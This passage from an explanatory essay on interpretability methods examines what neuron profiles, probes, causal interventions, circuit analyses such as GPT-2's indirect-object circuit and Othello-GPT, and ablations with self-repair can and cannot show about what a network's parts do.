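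Oskin requires a name to be checked against the model's behaviour, even when the list of tokens looks sensible. Three of his eight training runs failed and produced noticeably worse models, yet names derived from the weights described units' inputs more accurately in those models than in the good ones. As with the random networks, units can be easy to describe in a model that doesn't work well.

### When a profile is enough

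A profile justifies the claim that a unit performs subtask S, on a stated range of inputs, if it meets four conditions:

1. *Range.* The tests cover the whole stated range, including inputs where the unit is weakly active or silent.
2. *Effects.* The profile includes what the unit's activity changes, and those changes are the ones that the result of S should produce.
3. *Rivals.* For each serious alternative, there is a tested input on which it and S predict different responses, and the unit responds as S predicts.
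4. *New cases.* The reading correctly predicts responses to inputs that nobody used in arriving at it.

| Reading | Range | Effects | Rivals | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ and H₂ check the first pair | all binary inputs | as predicted | "the gap is 1" remains | none left in this range |
| K₃ checks the first pair | all binary inputs | removing it changes no answer | the same one remains | none left in this range |
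| Neuron 3b:379 detects curves | photographs and drawings | later neurons seem to use it | clocks and angles excluded | drawings largely as predicted |
| Haiku's feature adds 6 and 9 | all sums up to 99 + 99 | as predicted | "ends in 5" excluded | active on sums in other text |
| BERT's neuron detects questions about songs | one website | not tested | not excluded | failed on other text |
| GPT-2 XL's neuron detects days of the week | mostly top examples | not tested on its own | not excluded | failed on "Thursday" |
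| A random network's feature detects a word | varied text | no task to contribute to | often excluded | often as predicted |

The first row shows why the claim has to state its range. Neither training nor testing on binary digits can separate "the first pair differs" from "the gap is 1". The difference matters only to someone who wants to know what the network will do with other numbers, and that person must first test a wider range.

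How strictly to apply the conditions depends on how the explanation will be used. The evidence for neuron 3b:379 is good enough to explain how the network recognises round objects in ordinary photographs. But small changes to a drawing disrupted the neuron's response, so the evidence is too weak for someone who needs the neuron to respond correctly to images that an adversary has altered.

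## Whether decodable information is enough

Researchers who want to know whether a language model computes some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, can record the activations of a whole layer rather than a single neuron and train a probe to predict the property from them. The probe's success doesn't establish that the layer performs the subtask of finding the subject's number. Researchers had identified several reasons for this by about 2021.

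### What a probe measures

Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the network on many sentences and record the layer's activations for each one.
2. Label each sentence "singular" or "plural".
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations, leaving the network's own weights alone.
4. Test the classifier on new sentences.

The usual probe is a linear classifier. For each label, it multiplies the activations by a set of weights and adds up the products, then picks the label with the highest total. A non-linear probe has a hidden layer of its own and can learn more complicated rules.

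Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects a probe's success with information theory. If Z is the property and h the layer's activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know h. On average, a probe's loss on new sentences can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the subjects are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits shows that the layer carries at least 0.9 bits. A failed probe shows much less, because a better one might succeed.

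Showing that a layer contains some piece of information is a weak result. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues point out in *Conditional probing* (2021) that an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original, since someone with unlimited time could decrypt it. Similarly, no layer can carry more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. A layer can only make that information easier to extract, so the result depends on the kind of probe used.

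The comparison networks show how much this matters. Suppose we train probes to predict whether the first pair matches. The best possible accuracies on the sixteen binary inputs are:

| What the probe reads | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| The four input digits | 75% | 100% |
| H₁ to H₄ in the first network | 100% | 100% |
| The hidden layer of the network that adds up all the digits | 62.5% | 62.5% |

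The linear probe improves from 75% to 100% because of what H₁ and H₂ compute. The non-linear probe shows no such improvement, because it can compute H₁ and H₂ itself. Someone who used only the non-linear probe would locate the check in the input, before the network had computed anything.

### When the probe does the work

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect probes that learn too much of a task themselves. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the probe could succeed by memorising it for each word. For the control task, researchers give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the same kind of probe on those labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so any success comes from the probe memorising them. The difference between the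 two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the control task, we would learn very little about the network from it.

A related problem is that a layer may appear to lose information when it has only stopped copying it from the input. To address this, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues train one probe on the words' initial representations and another on those representations together with a later layer, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. The difference measures only what the layer adds. In ELMo, an older language model, ordinary comparisons with the input put the first layer at 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second at 0.16. The new method put them at 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline was in information already present in the words' initial representations.

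The drawback of preferring simple probes is that later layers of a network aren't linear and might use information that a linear probe misses. Yetman compares a probe to a child following the clues in a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow them, so can an adult, but an adult might succeed where the child fails.

### When the network ignores the information

A selective probe can still find information the network doesn't use. For example, it would find the result of the first check in K₃, which the first comparison network doesn't need for binary digits.

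In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using examples in which a property such as tense couldn't help with the answer. Probes could still predict the property from the models' activations. One reason is that the models started from word representations that already contained such information, and training didn't force them to discard it.

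Yanai Elazar and colleagues then tested what happens when the information is gone. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and removed the direction it relied on. If w is that direction, with length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

They repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property, then compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Hu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how important the information is to the model's behaviour. An easily decoded property may therefore matter less than one that is harder to decode.

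Finally, a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model with 30 billion parameters. According to Yetman, probes of this kind were between 72% and 97% accurate on the original data sets, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, sometimes to below chance. A probe that had learned to detect whether a statement's words are associated with each other would behave this way, since "Paris isn't in France" also contains the associated words "Paris" and "France".

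Neuroscientists face the same problem. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine looking for brain activity that represents the ripeness of apples, using a variety that tends to be red when ripe. Activity that represents colour will look as if it represents ripeness. The remedy is to include apples that are green when ripe. Yetman replies that such probes still reveal a correlation, which the network might exploit. This is fair, but a functional reading names a particular subtask, and "checks whether the statement is true" would name the wrong one.

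### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes that a layer's activations represent a property, relative to a task, if they meet three criteria:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property on some input.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and gives a test for each. A successful probe is enough to show that the activations carry information about a property. To test whether the model uses that information, we change the activations so that plausible probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse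 in the way we'd expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If removing information about number makes the two equally likely, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, we have probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

Keeping everything else the same is hard because nobody can list every other property. Harding suggests controlling for those that feature in plausible explanations and making the smallest change that works, so evidence of use can be stronger or weaker.

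To test for misrepresentation, we start from an input that the network gets wrong. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun. If we're right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

Yetman thinks the third criterion is unnecessary, partly because an accurate map can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success, as in the cases already mentioned. Yetman also argues that knowledge is a kind of representation, yet nobody can know something false. This second argument isn't convincing, because although we call a belief knowledge only if it is true, the same belief could have been false in other circumstances, and Harding requires only that error be possible.

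The criterion's test is worth running whether or not the criterion is necessary. Damaging a network usually makes its answers worse, so an intervention can easily lower performance by accident. If changing a single property corrects a wrong answer, the result is much harder to dismiss as an accident.

Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task, whereas a map of Toronto helps explain journeys between any two points in the city. That may be a good reason to want a more general account of representation, but Harding's version fits functional readings better, since a subtask is always part of some larger task.

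### A network that predicts Othello moves

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses the information a probe decodes concerns Othello, a two-player board game. On each move, a player places a disc on an 8 × 8 board and must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of their own. Trapped discs change colour, and one disc may change colour many times. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know the current colour of discs across the board.

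In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of moves so far. Its input included neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and each square was just one of sixty "words". They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been recalling memorised games.

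They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the layers. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did little better on the trained networks than on the random one. The non-linear probe did far better, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

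To test whether the network uses this board, they chose one square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They had to repeat this in each layer from the fourth onwards, because the next layer tended to undo the first edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors both illegal moves that were predicted and legal moves that were not. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not changed the predictions. On another 1,000 edited boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

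### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network trained on random legal games represents the board linearly after all. They found this by changing the probe's labels for discs from "black" and "white" to "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent).

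| Method | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Name the square's most common state at that point in a game | 61.8% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The comparison task helps explain the earlier failure. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Working out colour from ownership therefore requires checking whether two yes-or-no facts agree, which a linear probe can't do when it receives the facts separately. The non-linear probe could do this check itself, so the network may never compute colour even though the probe's outputs were accurate. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a model, since black and white are the natural categories for a spectator but not for a network that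 predicts moves for both sides.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added one fixed direction to the activations in every layer. This edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without it. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

### Whether Othello-GPT tracks the board

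Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how the probing results could mislead. The activations might contain only the list of moves, and a powerful probe that had learned the rules of Othello could compute the board from that list. The random network is some evidence against this, because its activations also preserve information about the moves, yet the probes did badly on them. The success of a linear probe is stronger evidence, because it has little capacity to apply rules. The best evidence is that the edits worked even on impossible boards. No list of moves leads to such a board, so a network that used only the list would not be expected to give the right moves for it.

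So the network's later layers use the board information that outsiders can decode, responding to these directions as a player would respond to the discs. But "tracks the board" could also mean that the network updates a stored board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do that, because a game can last sixty moves and the network has only eight layers in which to apply changes in sequence. Nanda and colleagues were therefore surprised to find a direction that represents which discs the latest move had flipped. Changing it affected the predictions too.

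The directions show where the network stores the result, but not which parts compute it. Nanda and colleagues identified the parts that compute whether a square is empty. A square is non-empty once someone has played there, and attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have been played. A linear probe's accuracy at telling empty from occupied squares rises from 76.8% before those heads to 98.9% just after them. Some heads attend only to "my" moves and others only to "yours", which fits the new labels but is far from explaining how the network works out colours.

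The network also does not always seem to need the whole board. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often become readable at an earlier layer than the board does, even if we count only the squares that make those moves legal. By then few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to the network's representation of the board worked after the thirtieth move, with 0.11 errors on average against 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that it makes a rough prediction early and uses the board to refine it.

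Later research has mostly supported the basic finding. Yetman cites a separate 2023 study that also found a linear representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that language models trained on Othello games learn the game's structure instead of just memorising patterns. It describes a world model as ideally a *homomorphism*, a mapping that preserves structure, so that changes on the board correspond to changes in the activations. This is a higher standard than decoding each position correctly, and the edits are the most direct evidence on whether a model meets it.

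We can therefore say that the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions together perform the subtask of supplying the board state to the layers that choose legal moves, a conclusion the probes alone wouldn't have justified.

### Attention heads that resemble brain activity

Researchers can also find out what a unit encodes by comparing it with a brain doing the same task, but the brain too may contain information without using it. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can decode an image's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the image.

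*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether the attention heads that most resemble brain activity are the ones a language model depends on. The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. People saw icons while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and the models received words or symbols. For each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight patterns, the researchers measured how much the brain's responses to the two patterns differed and how much a head's outputs differed. A head resembles the brain in this sense if its outputs are similar for the same pairs as the brain's responses.

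Across seventeen models, this resemblance barely correlated with a head's measured effect on the right answer (0.017 on average). The researchers then removed heads from highest to lowest score on some measure, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
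| Largest measured effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best at encoding the abstract pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The heads in the top row predictably mattered most, since the researchers chose them by their effects. Removing the brain-like heads also did more damage than removing random heads in fifteen of the seventeen models.

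The clearest case of resemblance without use was a group that Pinier and colleagues call novelty heads, which attend to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all seventeen models, their attention matched where people looked. Removing 800 of them from a model with 5,120 heads lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%. The match with human gaze is hard to interpret because the odd one out is also the answer in five of the eight patterns, and the match was much weaker in the other three. Small effects from removal may also mean that other heads do the same job.

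In the same model, the researchers removed 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols. Accuracy on the task fell by 5.5 points, even though a probing classifier could still decode the pattern from the outputs of later heads 100% of the time.

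## Whether a causal effect shows which subtask is performed

If removing a unit makes a network's answers worse, the unit matters to that behaviour, but the result doesn't show what the unit does. Hu and colleagues call mattering to a behaviour "causal relevance" and what the unit does its "causal role", and point out that the same effect often fits several accounts of the role.

Setting K₁ and K₂ to zero makes the worked network answer "same" on every input, and so does setting H₁ to H₄ to zero. The wrong answers are therefore identical, even though H₁ to H₄ check the two pairs and K₁ and K₂ compare the results. Swapping activations between inputs can distinguish these subtasks. K₁ and K₂ are both 0 on (0,0,0,0) and on (1,0,1,0), so copying them from either input has the same effect. The first pair matches only in the first of these inputs, so K₁ and K₂ can't be passing on whether it matches.

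An intervention's effect can also come largely from how the rest of the system reacts. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. They recommend stating the operation a unit is supposed to perform, then working out which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

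### The causal ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, like the rungs of a ladder. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using a language model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What the answer doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can we predict refusal from a layer's activations? | that the layer computes refusal |
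| Intervention | Does replacing those activations change how often the model refuses? | that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's refusals, what change would have made it refuse? | that the same change would work on other prompts |

Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. For example, researchers who remove a circuit and see a behaviour change have evidence about the effect of that kind of removal on the prompts they tested. But they often conclude that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour, a claim that Joshi and colleagues place on the top rung.

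They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic when someone has specified the change exactly. We can run a network on the same input with and without the change, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. For example, if we set H₁ to 0 in the worked network on input (1,0,1,1), y is 0, so the network would have answered "same". Finding a suitable change, or predicting what it would do on other inputs, is much harder.

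Even this counterfactual doesn't establish the role of H₁, because we would expect the same result whether H₁ detected that the first digit is larger or detected any mismatch. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate an *equivalence class*. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. To establish a component's role, we likewise need an intervention whose result would differ between the possible roles.

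### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to assign roles throughout a circuit. It studies how GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect-object identification. A simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

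They measured performance by the *logit difference*, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Over many such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

To decide where to attend, a head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position so far. It then brings over information, called the *value*, from the positions that match best. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.)

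| Class of head | Attends from | Attends to | Alleged subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | "went" or whatever follows the first "John" | first "John" | record which word came before |
| Induction | second "John" | the word after the first "John" | signal the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from "John" |
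| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | names, in varying patterns | copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. An ordinary interchange intervention on a head affects everything after it, so it can't separate a head that writes the answer from one that helps another head to write it. They therefore introduced *path patching*:

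1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Choose a head and a target, such as the output or the queries of the name movers.
3. Run the original again, but give the target what it would have received if that head had its activation from the other version. The change reaches the target only directly, and not through other attention heads.
4. Recompute everything after the target and measure the change in the logit difference.

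Three heads had large positive effects on the output, and two had large negative ones. These effects showed that the heads were relevant, so "Interpretability in the Wild" then tested what the positive heads do. They gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its score. The paper also used the weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These tests support the label "name mover" much better than the damage from removing the heads would.

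Wang and colleagues' tests of the duplicate token and induction heads came closest to separating two possible roles. The heads might pass on which name is repeated or where it first occurred, and removing them would hurt performance in either case. When the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that indicated a different position, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. So the duplicate token and induction heads mainly pass on a position. The team still hadn't worked out how the induction heads do this, and they omitted some checks on the duplicate token heads for lack of time.

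### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole. Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model. Let F(C) be the average when only the circuit C works normally and every other head has its average activation on sentences with three unrelated names. They proposed three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit does about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
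- *Completeness*: removing any set K of the circuit's heads harms the circuit and the model about equally, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K whose removal makes v matter, so |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. In the completeness test, removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a deliberate search for bad cases found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's score. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's score.

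A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. It did worse than the full circuit on completeness when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and about as badly in the deliberate search. A faithful circuit can therefore leave out relevant parts, and it may not be the only circuit that would pass. The choice of ablation matters here too, and according to *CircuitKIT* (2026) it can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

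None of the three criteria tests whether the components perform the roles assigned to them. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" would leave every score unchanged. This matters more now that programs do much of the searching for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* contrasts manual research, which includes interpreting each component, with automated methods that return only a set of parts and connections. That set may also be incomplete. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that its method never found the negative name movers when it searched for parts that raise the logit difference. With a different measure and a lower threshold, it found them, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't listed.

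Language models can supply the missing labels, but an automated researcher that labels this circuit's heads correctly may be recalling published work instead of investigating the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main classes of head and refers to published accounts of them.

New predictions are a better test of roles. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the increase wasn't caused just by adding a sentence. The team admits that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They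 also left the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers largely unexplained, although the model can't do the task when all of these layers except the first are removed.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

The two negative name movers puzzled Wang and colleagues, who guessed that such heads might help the model hedge its bets. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary web text. They concluded that it has one main role, which has nothing to do with names in particular:

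1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's score.

For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". On the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers correctly predict "Mary", but the head lowers that score too because "Mary" has already appeared.

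Evidence from both text samples and the model's weights supports the new description. The team sampled text from the 5% of cases where the head helped the model most, and 80% of the sample fitted all three steps. They also calculated from the weights how the head would treat each token in the vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most. For 96%, predicting the token made the head attend to it more than to any other token.

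They then tested how much of the head's effect the description covers. They replaced the head's output with a reduced version that kept only its attention to words the model was already likely to predict, and only the part of the output that lowers those same words. If D_reduced is how far this moves the model's predictions on average, and D_removed is how far they move when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its average, the share explained is

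1 − D_reduced / D_removed = 76.9%.

This test is stricter than showing that removing the head has an effect, because it removes everything the head does except the proposed role. That role still leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act.

The earlier measurements correctly showed that the head lowers the score of "Mary", but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the head's job everywhere is to move names in reverse. Roles that researchers find on one task sometimes carry over to others. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that the indirect-object task shares computational steps with a task about coloured objects, but warns against assuming that such reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

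### Induction heads and learning from context

Researchers have reassessed the role of induction heads in the opposite direction. They define these heads by a pattern of behavior. If "Zorblatt" followed "Professor" earlier in a text, then at the next "Professor" an induction head attends to "Zorblatt" and raises the score of "Zorblatt" as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued more broadly that these heads play a major role in *in-context learning* in general, including in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights.

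*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) proposed a different mechanism. Certain heads seem to produce a *function vector*, a compact encoding of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the capital of a country. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. The paper found that only some of the most influential heads behaved like induction heads on repeated random text.

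In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random sequences. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores were correlated, and a top head on one score was typically around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

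This correlation affected the ablation results. Removing the top induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, as earlier studies had found. But in models with over a billion parameters, when Yin and Steinhardt kept the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, removing the other top induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The apparent contribution of induction heads had therefore come mostly from heads that were also function-vector heads.

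The older evidence used "in-context learning" in a different sense, so it wasn't simply wrong. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap shrank as model size increased. In the smallest model, both kinds of head also had similar effects on accuracy. Many function-vector heads began training as induction heads and changed later, so a head's role in a model can depend on when in training someone studies it.

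In GPT-2 small's name circuit, the induction heads have yet another use, which is to pass on the position of a repeated name rather than predict the next word. "Induction head" is best understood as a name for an attention and copying pattern that can serve different purposes in different tasks.

Yin and Steinhardt's result shows that models can learn from examples without most induction heads while the function-vector heads are intact. It is weaker evidence that the induction heads contribute nothing, because other parts of the model may have compensated for their removal.

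### When the rest of the network compensates

Suppose a small network outputs P + Q + R, where P is 1 on the inputs we care about, Q = max(0, 1 − P), and R is always 0.

| Unit set to zero | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P alone performs the subtask in the intact network, yet removing it changes nothing. Removing only Q also changes nothing, so Q looks as irrelevant as R. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activations and the same effects in every test of one unit at a time in the intact network.

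Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to copy the name. They labelled the eight of these with the largest effects "backup name movers", although only four had closely resembled name movers before the removal. In Gong and colleagues' slightly different set-up, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

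To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set S removed. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

effect of removing u when S is missing − effect of removing u when S is present.

In the small network, Q scores 1 and R scores 0. In GPT-2 small, this ranking put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the method wasn't just finding heads that react to any disturbance.

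*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's *direct effect* is what its output adds to the right token's score without passing through later parts. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

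A network can compensate for a removed unit without another unit taking over its subtask. Before producing its output, a transformer divides its activations by a number that reflects their overall size. Removing a head tends to shrink that number, which scales up everything else. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. Copy suppression also contributes, because head 10.7 has less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on the name task to the two negative heads pushing less against the answer.

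Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think most self-repair works in this way. On their view, the compensating units are *counterweights* that always respond to the strength of some signal, and removal just takes the signal away. Complete removal can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on in an emergency, so they varied the signal by degrees. A switch would do nothing until the signal fell below some level, whereas a counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line. They write it as

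E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one, and a counterweight has a negative γ. In four models that judged statements true or false, 68 of the 81 units they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all of them as counterweights.

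The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these units, although other smooth curves might fit as well. But Q can be both a "counterweight" and a "backup". It contributes nothing while P works normally, as a dormant backup should, and its contribution rises in a straight line as P's falls. Whether the model has a backup or a counterweight may be partly a choice of description.

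It is also unclear why networks compensate. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found layers compensating for one another in models trained without it. Networks can compensate even when a component is not completely removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found compensation when the weights of selected heads were stored at very low precision, which left the heads active but less accurate.

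A small effect from removal therefore can't distinguish K₃, which the comparison network doesn't need on binary digits, from P, which performs the whole subtask. To tell such cases apart, researchers can remove suspected backups along with the unit, or measure what the unit sends directly to its target before the rest of the network responds.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

It is hard to know how often such methods mislead, because nobody knows the true roles of the parts of a trained network. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a system that engineers understand. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, and recorded the chip's activity as it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

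Jonas and Kording (2017) removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some games but not others, and some of them mattered to only one. The transistors that mattered to only one game help with simple operations such as addition, which that game happened to need in a way the others didn't. It would therefore be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors", as the usual reasoning from lesions would suggest.

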